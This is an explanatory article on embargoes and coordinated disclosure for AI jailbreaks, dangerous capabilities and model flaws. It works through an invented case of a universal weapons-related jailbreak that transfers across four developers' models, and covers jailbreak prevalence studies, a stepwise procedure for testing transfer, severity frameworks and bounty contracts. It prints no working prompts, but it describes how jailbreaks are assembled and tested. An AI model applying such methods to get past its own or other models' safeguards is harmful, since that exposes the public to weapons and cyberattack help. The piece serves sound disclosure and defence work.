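# Sharing dangerous AI model weaknesses under embargo: who is told, for how long, and what happens when it leaks

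## What an embargo is and how AI weaknesses differ from software bugs

In computer security, an embargo is an agreement among several organizations to keep a weakness secret until a set date or event, so that they have time to prepare a defence. Software companies have used embargoes for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program tells the people who can repair it, and everyone who knows keeps quiet until the repair is ready. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now receive similar reports. A report might describe a way of wording a request that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or a test result showing that a model can do something its makers had hoped it could not. These developers also have to decide whom to tell and how long to stay silent. Much of the software practice carries over to AI, but some does not, mostly because it is less clear what it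 means to "fix" a model than to fix a program.

Embargoes are part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988, reduces the practice to two questions in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017): what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The people involved keep asking these questions until they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

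### A software bug, from private report to public fix

In an invented example, a few volunteers maintain a free software library that opens image files, and thousands of other programs use it. A researcher notices that a malformed image can make the library run any instructions hidden in the file. The researcher builds a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit the weakness. In this case, it is a harmless image that makes the computer open its calculator.

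The researcher could post the image online the same afternoon, which security people call full disclosure. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, points out in explaining its own embargoes that full disclosure gives attackers a head start while users have no patch to install. So the researcher writes to the maintainers in private.

The next steps follow a fairly settled routine, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, sets out in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. The maintainers acknowledge the report within a day or two and check that the weakness is real. They agree with the researcher how long to keep it quiet, though organizations differ a good deal on the right deadline. They write the patch in private, because an observant attacker who sees it being tested can work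 out what it is for. They also reserve a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so users can later look up whether the problem affects them.

The maintainers may first alert an advance-notice list, the organizations that learn of a weakness before the public does. OpenSSF calls it an embargo list. For the image library, it might include companies that bundle the library into operating systems and cloud services that run it for customers. OpenSSF justifies early notice on the grounds that those customers cannot install the patch themselves and depend on the provider, and it warns against using the list to give prominent users special treatment. The notice goes out one to thirty working days before publication.

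On the agreed day, the maintainers end the embargo by releasing the patch with an advisory that describes the weakness and credits the researcher. Users remain at risk until they install the patch, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the weakness. OpenSSF therefore expects that withholding the details after release delays attackers by a few days at most.

CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as a social agreement among independent parties, unlike a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a contract that forbids sharing stated information and can carry legal penalties. Anyone may leave an embargo at any time, but people comply mainly because the others may exclude them from the next case. CERT/CC also says an embargo needs an unambiguous end date, typically a few days to a few months away, and nobody may postpone publication indefinitely by setting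 a distant date or repeatedly extending a near one. An embargo should include as few people as the repair requires, since a larger group and a longer wait each make failure more likely. When it ends, the participants may publish but don't have to.

### Why so many parties get involved

CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that hit about 6,000 computers in November 1988, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Staff at DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities that were trying to stop the worm, and did not want to repeat the experience. By December, DARPA had announced a Computer Emergency Response Team with its coordination center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. DARPA said there were too many kinds of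 computer and network for any one organization to keep all the necessary expertise in-house, which is still true.

Today the more common reason is shared code. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an association of teams that handle such emergencies, with more than 840 member teams in April 2026, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) names the parties by their place in the supply chain. An upstream vendor supplies a component and a downstream vendor builds it into something else. Peer vendors use the same component or have each written their own version of the same technology. In the invented example, the image library is upstream, a phone maker that includes it is downstream, and two phone makers that include it are peers.

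News of a weakness can fail to get through at any of these points. The upstream project may not know who uses its code, and the researcher almost certainly doesn't. A vendor that has the information may keep it from its peers for competitive advantage, which FIRST lists among the causes of failed coordination. Even a vendor that patches its own product and announces the patch can expose the others, because attackers can learn from the published fix where to look in other vendors' products. This last problem is the main argument for a multi-party embargo, which binds several organizations because the same weakness affects, or needs repair by, more than one of them. Unless the weakness is already public or under attack, FIRST advises giving vendors a "reasonable embargo period". Most researchers seem willing to do this. In a survey of about 400 that FIRST cites, 92% followed some form of coordinated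 disclosure and 4% went straight to the public.

A coordinator is the person or organization that runs the embargo, passing reports between the parties and keeping the timetable. CERT/CC is the best-known example. If twenty organizations each talk directly to all the others, they have 190 separate conversations to keep secure and consistent, and a coordinator reduces that to twenty. A coordinator can also find vendors the researcher has never heard of and step in when a researcher and a vendor disagree.

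### Three kinds of AI weakness

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Those safeguards include the model's training to decline certain requests and, often, separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

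A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm even when the model works as designed. For example, a model that is good at finding security holes helps both the people who defend a network and those who want to break into it. No safeguard has failed and there may be nothing to repair, so a report of a dangerous capability is closer to a warning than to a bug report.

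A model flaw is any other defect in a model, or in the system around it, that causes harm or exposes data. Examples include a chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages and a screening tool that marks down applicants from one region. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use "flaw" more broadly, for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, which would include most jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is more useful for planning an embargo because jailbreaks and other flaws have different remedies.

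Researchers disagree about how much AI weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2022 that weaknesses in machine learning are often fundamentally different. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) set out the arguments on both sides in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. One side argues that attacks on AI systems exploit something new, because these systems follow rules inferred from data, while ordinary programs follow instructions that people wrote. The other argues that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. This second view, which judges a weakness by its outcome, seems right for deciding whether the weakness deserves attention. But the mechanism matters a great deal for running an embargo, because an embargo is a wait for a repair and the mechanism determines whether one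 is coming.

| Weakness | Can it be reproduced exactly? | Is there a complete fix? | Who can apply it? | Does it transfer to others' products? | Can secrecy ever end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Usually, on the same version | Usually, a patch | The vendor writes it; users or providers install it | Where products share code or a design | Yes, when the patch is out |
| Jailbreak | Often only as a success rate | Seldom; developers block known methods | Each developer, for models it hosts | Often, even without shared code | For hosted models, once developers block it; for open weights, perhaps never |
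| Dangerous capability | As a score over repeated tests | No; developers can restrict access or retrain | The developer; outsiders can protect likely targets | Models of similar strength may share it | For the fact that it exists, yes; for the details, perhaps not |
| Model flaw | Exactly in ordinary code; statistically in learned behaviour | Often in ordinary code; less often in learned behaviour | The developer, or the company that built the product | To products built on the same model | Usually, after those products change |

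A software engineer would first notice the difference when trying to reproduce a weakness. A model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a proof of concept may be a success rate, such as 37 out of 50 attempts. As Cattell and colleagues put it, models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss the odd message, so a report of one missed message is much less useful than a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter. Developers can also change a hosted model without users seeing a new version number, and outsiders can then no longer reproduce the original problem, whereas anyone could download last month's version of the image library and check.

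A fix is harder to define for a jailbreak than for a software bug, and experts disagree about how quickly one can be made. Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, since a developer may well be able to block a reported method quickly but have no way to stop the next one. One of these two critics found many universal jailbreaks, which suggests that there will be a next one. The normal result for a jailbreak is what software maintainers call a partial patch, which they use as a fallback. When a full repair won't be ready in time, OpenSSF advises releasing a change that makes the attack much more difficult and telling users plainly that it is incomplete.

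Sometimes it isn't obvious whom to tell about an AI weakness. CERT/CC once issued a warning that attackers could fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It then had to decide whom to notify. The inventors of the method had no control over the systems that used it, and there was no list of the companies using it. A jailbreak found in a named company's chatbot is easier to report because there is at least that company to tell, but it is harder to work out who else has the same problem.

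### Transfer and open weights

A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another, often another developer's. The clearest public evidence is CERT/CC's April 2025 notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One of the two methods worked on the services of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with almost the same wording each time. The other worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own and saw a greater risk in the number of services it affected. It also reported that various vendors had changed their services in response, but the notice includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. Readers have no way to judge how thorough the other companies' changes were.

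Those eight companies are peers in FIRST's sense, but it is harder for them to learn that they share a weakness. Two phone makers can tell from their parts lists that they use the same image library, whereas two AI developers whose models are vulnerable to the same prompt may share no identifiable component, so the only way to learn who is affected is to try the prompt on each model. Weaknesses can also spread through a shared component, as in ordinary software, because many products run on a model that another company built. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute says that people who spot a problem in one system are not checking whether other vendors and integrators share it. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper that introduces a common reporting tool for AI flaws,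 organizations that receive such reports do not share them with others by default.

Open weights create a problem that rarely arises in this form with software embargoes. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquired in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy of the model, and the developer can neither recall nor update it. The image library's maintainers can't update other people's copies either, but a person running the faulty library is the potential victim and has every reason to install the patch. A person using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon is the attacker and prefers the old copy, so better safeguards in the next release don't protect anyone from an attacker who keeps it.

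### The worked case

The worked case, which is invented, combines these difficulties. An independent researcher finds a prompting method that gets a model made by developer A to give weapons-related help. The researcher then finds that, with small changes, the method also works on models from developers B, C and D, and has not yet told anyone. A, B and C run their models on their own servers, where a new filter takes effect for every user at once. D has released its model as open weights, which thousands of people have downloaded and other companies have built products on.

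If only A, B and C were involved, the case would be much like the image library. The researcher would report the method, the three developers would block it, and someone would eventually publish an account of it. An early fix by A would reveal less than a software patch does, because a filter on A's servers leaves no public code for an attacker to compare. D's case is different because the method will still work on copies of its model that people have already downloaded, even if D releases a new model with stronger safeguards and warns the companies that use the old one. Publishing the full method, this year or in five years, would let anyone who has kept a copy use it. Never publishing it would violate CERT/CC's rule against indefinite embargoes and leave the companies that build on D's model unaware of what it will do.

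How much that matters depends partly on what people could get from those copies without the researcher's method. Someone with the weights and some technical skill can often train the refusals out of a model altogether, so the method adds little for them, but a prompt to copy and paste could greatly help someone without that skill.

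## Judging whether a finding needs an embargo

The researcher in the worked case has told nobody yet and must first decide whether the finding needs an embargo. An embargo is worthwhile only if publication would give attackers something they lack and someone can use the delay to fix or mitigate the weakness. Many findings don't meet both conditions. For example, a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear gives attackers nothing useful, and one that has circulated on forums for months is no longer secret.

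Six questions are enough to decide most cases. How much harm does the finding enable? How reliably does it work? How wide a range of requests does it cover? How much of it is already public? Could the people who receive the report do anything useful with it? Does the weakness also work on other developers' models?

### Harm, reliability and breadth

A finding is harmful to the extent that it lets an attacker do more than they could with search engines, textbooks and whatever models already answer. An alarming answer may be wrong or already in a textbook, and people who are good at jailbreaking models often can't tell. The human graders for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, were experts in jailbreaks but not in weapons, so they counted a technical answer as a success if it was specific and consistent enough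 for a specialist to check. Meeting that standard shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the answer was correct. A researcher who needs to know can show a specialist a redacted part of the answer without revealing the prompt.

A jailbroken model can still give good answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the strongest models lost almost none under the most advanced jailbreaks.

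A reported success rate should include the number of attempts. In the worked case, the method succeeded on A's model in 40 of 50 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Low rates can matter too, because attackers can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, includes Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026. It lists the chance that one attempt gets past the model's safeguards as 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, twenty attempts at 5.7% would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may well ban the account after the first few, although nobody can ban a person who is running a downloaded copy of D's model.

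The number of harmful requests a jailbreak works on matters because building a weapon takes many steps, and a method that gets an answer for one step may fail at the next. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Other testers may use a different threshold, so a researcher who calls a jailbreak universal should also record how many different requests it worked on.

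### What is already public, and who could act

Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 components, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, a person could find such material in about fifteen minutes of searching. But the components allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so a working combination may be unknown even if all its parts are public. The researcher therefore has to check whether the assembled method is already public, preferably without pasting it into a search engine.

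Sometimes the whole attack method is already public and still works. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026, a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked without any change. Keeping the result quiet would have protected almost nobody. Publishing it revealed that DeepSeek had not fixed a known problem, which companies building on the model had good reason to want to know.

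An embargo gives recipients time to act, so it serves no purpose if none of them can. Even then, if the harm is grave and no defence exists, publishing the full method would mainly help attackers, and the researcher may do better to announce that the weakness exists but withhold the method.

### Testing transfer without spreading the method

If a weakness also works on other developers' models, the researcher needs to report it to them too. Testing for this is awkward because every prompt sent to a hosted model goes to a company that hasn't agreed to keep anything secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protection for good-faith researchers may not clearly cover it.

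To save money, Timm and colleagues tried each of 1,500 candidate attacks on a small sample of requests, then used the full set only for the candidates that passed. Their procedure is a partial guide for a researcher who wants to keep a finding quiet and could adapt it for that purpose.

1. Start with an open-weight model on a computer that the researcher controls, so that nothing leaves the machine. In the worked case, this is D's model. A success there is a warning about the others. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that attackers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems. It isn't proof, since hosted models usually have extra filters.
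2. On hosted models, begin with a stand-in, meaning a request that the model refuses but whose answer would do no damage. A stand-in can mislead. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported from the UK AI Security Institute's testing that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.
3. Send a few real requests directly to the developer's own service, with no reseller in between, and stop as soon as the answer is clear.
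4. Grade the replies by hand or with a model on the same controlled computer, and keep a record of success or failure without the dangerous text. Academic testers often have a commercial model do the grading, which would hand the finding to one more company.
5. Stop once two developers' models have failed. The rest can test their own models after they receive the report.

It takes far fewer attempts to show that a method transfers to another model than to show that it doesn't. Three successes in five attempts are enough to show transfer, but no successes in ten are still consistent with a true success rate of about one in four. A model that refuses the original prompt may also still be vulnerable to a new one that uses the same mechanism. Timm and colleagues expected exact public prompts to do poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, and they found that the mechanism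 transfers better when someone writes a new prompt around it. The researcher in the worked case tested all four models, which was more than the decision required.

### How often jailbreaks transfer, and how common universal ones are

Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, tested whether jailbreak prompts adapted to one image generator also work on others. The test used 100 harmful requests and three generators, two commercial and one open. Prompts that the PAST2HARM method had adapted to one generator were tried on the other two, and they succeeded between 52.7% and 56.0% of the time across the six pairings. The average success rate on the generators they were adapted to was 62.3%, so the prompts lost little effectiveness when used on a different generator.

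These numbers are rough because a single AI model judged the results, few of the requests concerned biological weapons, and the paper's abstract gives higher success rates (67% to 100%) than its own comparison of the three generators. Still, the six transfer figures are close together and fit what CERT/CC reported in 2025 about jailbreaks that work on different companies' models.

Mukhopadhyay notified the relevant safety teams before submitting the paper, had no confirmation of a fix when writing it, and released the prompts. Other researchers had already published the basic method for text models, so a long embargo could have kept only its extension to images secret.

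Timm and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common universal jailbreaks are, and their study is the source of the "tens to hundreds" figure that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. In July 2026, Timm's team tested 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak components, and another 500 that an experienced attacker had put together, on the leading models of four developers. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

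| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low because, judged against human labels, the team's automatic graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. The zeros warrant more caution because the team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are expensive but work better against strong safeguards. Within weeks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies had reported in December 2025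 that the UK institute could jailbreak every leading model it tested, though the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. All four developers' models have changed since, or soon will, and the differences between them will probably last longer than the exact figures.

Whether a jailbreak should be kept secret depends partly on how well the model is defended. A new universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 was one among hundreds, and hiding it would hardly have slowed an attacker with $58 to spend. The same discovery on Claude Fable 5 would have been rare and worth keeping secret. When a method works on several models, the level of secrecy should therefore depend on the best-defended one, because attackers gain most from learning how to break that model.

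### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

The nearest thing to a common severity scale is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which Anthropic published as an early draft in mid-2026. It appeared soon after a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 (described in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's collaborators on the framework included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CJS was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software bugs.

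There are five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score goes to output at the level of a specialist, or output that greatly speeds up a specialist's work, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out.
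- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with AI models, someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

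The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives an initial level. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output so dangerous that it needs its own response, a weakness with no near-term remedy, and a combination with other unfixed findings that makes each one worse.

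Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have been serious. The same finding today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Since the rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, an assessor has to date the score and revisit it.

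A high CJS level is a reason for a developer to act quickly, but it doesn't show whether secrecy would help. If someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, its discoverability score rises because more attackers can use it, but an embargo can no longer keep it secret. A weakness that nobody can fix soon may also get a higher level, although delaying disclosure would do little to protect anyone.

None of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft covers transfer, meaning whether a jailbreak also works on other developers' models. Breadth measures the range of attacks, not the number of developers affected, so a jailbreak that works on four companies' models can score the same as one that works on a single company's. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method published by 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, does count this. It gives 40% of the weight to the breadth of vendors and models affected,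 30% to flexibility across subjects and 30% to the danger of the output. But it has no separate term for what attackers could already do, which is the strongest part of Anthropic's draft. A researcher deciding on an embargo needs to consider both transfer and what attackers could already do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

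### Who does the grading

Publishing a severity scale leaves open who should apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see, and that a finding one developer treats as top severity might barely interest another. They add that developers have a motive to grade low, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes that even with its contacts, developers contest the severity of its findings and alone set the timetable for fixes. More broadly, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

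Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the decision would be counted in published statistics. Later, a third party would grade findings for all developers.

Anthropic's draft partly addresses the criticism. According to Quartz, the company acknowledged that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. It also invited critique of its criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework and want other developers to join in and extend it beyond cyberattacks. Google is helping to write the CJS rubric, although it declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks.

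The rule against lowering a score doesn't stop a developer that wants a lower level from giving a lower mark for capability gain at the start, and nobody outside would know unless the marks and the reasons were public. A researcher whose payment or reputation depends on severity has a motive to grade high, which is a reason to use an independent grader. There is also a fair case for keeping part of a weapons rubric private, because listing exactly which details make an answer dangerous would show an attacker what to look for. An independent expert could still see the private part.

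### Scoring the worked case

The CJS framework covers cyberattacks, so it applies to the worked case only by analogy. Capability gain is well above zero, because a specialist who saw redacted excerpts judged that the answers went beyond what open sources offer. Breadth is high. Ease of weaponization is also high, because anyone can paste the prompt. Discoverability is zero while the researcher keeps quiet, but would rise to the maximum if the prompt leaked. The copies of D's model have no near-term remedy, which gives an assessor grounds to raise the total.

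The six questions give a more direct answer about secrecy. All the details in the table are invented.

| Question | Answer in the worked case | Answer that would have favoured plain publication |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does it enable? | Help beyond what open sources offer | Textbook material, or errors that only an expert could correct |
| How reliably does it work? | 40 of 50 attempts on A's model | One success that nobody can repeat |
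| How wide is it? | Most of the weapons-related requests tried | One harmless request |
| How much is public? | The components, but not the combination | The whole method, in usable form |
| Can a recipient act? | A, B and C can block it; D can warn companies that use its model | Only users can protect themselves, and they need the details to do it |
| Does it transfer? | Yes, to all four models | None; transfer affects only how many developers to tell |

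The researcher should seek a multi-party embargo, because publishing before A, B and C have blocked the method would give attackers a prompt that works on three widely used services as well as on D's model.

A single different answer could have changed this decision. If the researcher had found the same prompt on a public forum, it would have been sensible to tell all four developers at once and publish a warning the same day, without repeating the prompt. If the specialist had recognized every answer from an undergraduate textbook, the researcher could have published the whole method as an ordinary result about weak safeguards. If the method had worked only on A's model, the researcher would still have had good reason to keep it quiet, but would have needed an agreement only with A.

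## Reporting the finding: channels, contracts and the right to tell others

The researcher in the worked case has decided to keep the finding secret and now has to report it to each of the four developers. The main difficulty in reporting a software bug is usually finding the right address, but a developer may accept a jailbreak report only from someone who has signed a contract, and that contract may forbid telling the other three.

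### The routes in late 2026

| Route | Who may use it | What they sign | May they tell other developers or a government? | When may they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | An NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | People whom Anthropic invites | An NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
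| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | No NDA | Other affected developers, yes; no NDA prevents telling a government | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Nobody, for jailbreaks; Google and SpaceXAI offer general feedback channels | Nothing | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Nothing | Yes, the reporter picks the recipients | The reporter decides |

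In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme covers its leading models from GPT-5.6 onward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which describes the previous round, states that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." To win the full reward in that round, a participant needed a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A method that needed rewording for each question would have earned a smaller award at most.

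People whom OpenAI turns down have few alternatives. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to the private campaigns, though the company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix (OpenAI, 2026). Ordinary security flaws can earn far more, now up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

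Anthropic's weapons-related bounty is also private. In May 2025, Anthropic opened a round that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet released, and said it kept the programme invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025). Later that month it moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that forbids participants to reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" to anyone outside the programme unless Anthropic expressly agrees.

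Anthropic's terms for cyberattack jailbreaks are much looser. It launched that programme in mid-2026, around the time it restored access to Claude Fable 5, and runs it through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, and may tell other affected developers and publish once the timing is agreed, but Anthropic doesn't pay. They think the company is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons because the US government's reported intervention over Fable 5 put it under pressure to show a credible process. Another reason may be that a security hole found by a jailbroken model can be patched, whereas a correct answer about a weapon stays dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt.

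Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer, which is slightly too strong for Anthropic. The May 2026 policy for Anthropic's ordinary security bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope, but it gives an email address for reporting them and requests enough detail to replicate the problem. It does not specify what the sender may do afterwards. For the security flaws the policy does cover, Anthropic asks researchers to tell no third party "until you have received written confirmation from us", but they "are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services". A researcher can therefore tell another company about a flaw in that company's product without mentioning Anthropic's. Someone reporting a jailbreak could sensibly do the same.

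### Developers with no channel for jailbreaks

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Google's bug bounty programme accepted reports of several kinds of attack on models, including training data extraction and model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta's programme accepted only privacy and security issues. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded jailbreaks.

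Google points people to the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those. One is a thumbs-down button that offers labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but produces no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular response, and neither has a place to describe a method that would produce hundreds more.

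SpaceXAI's bounty programme excludes "model issues" and gives an email address for them. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI. The message included screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. The only reply was automated. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without answering. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is coming, and so has no basis for deciding how long to stay quiet.

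### One report to several recipients

A researcher whose finding affects four companies has to fill in four forms. Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions released FLARE-AI in July 2026 to address this problem. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations in some way.

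The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops and gives guidance on where to report it, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the reporter completes six required fields and any optional ones that seem useful. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can simply download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, flaw databases and coordinators. These include CERT/CC, so a jailbreak report can enter the process that already handles multi-party software embargoes. The tool doesn't keep a copy by default.

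When a report names an affected model, FLARE-AI automatically adds the relevant organizations to the list of recipients. These can include incident databases, several of which publish what they receive, so anyone who wants an embargo should check the list carefully. A reporter with a weapons-related jailbreak that still works should remove those databases and leave the prompt out of the form. The tool is new, and although its developers tested prototypes with security researchers who had real flaws to report, they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several organizations have committed to receiving its reports, but not to acting on them.

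0DIN also accepts jailbreaks for any developer's models. In a post about the Fable 5 suspension, it wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks for the model when another researcher's jailbreak made headlines, and that it tests each new model against everything that has worked before. Attackers would want a large collection of working jailbreaks, so before submitting, a researcher should ask which developers 0DIN will tell, and when.

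### Why a permanent NDA is not an embargo

Under CERT/CC's principles, an embargo has an end date and anyone may leave it early. The nondisclosure clause in Anthropic's weapons bounty has no end date. A fix would end an embargo, but this clause covers even resolved jailbreaks, so researchers stay bound unless Anthropic releases them. OpenAI's published wording gives no end date either.

A permanent NDA can also keep other affected developers from finding out. Suppose the researcher joined A's bounty and submitted the method. B, C and D would have the same weakness, and the researcher would need A's permission to warn them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous because the NDAs don't clearly permit a report to another developer. That ambiguity is probably enough to keep most people quiet, because an independent researcher can't afford to test the question in court. So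 this kind of contract does the most damage when a jailbreak affects many models.

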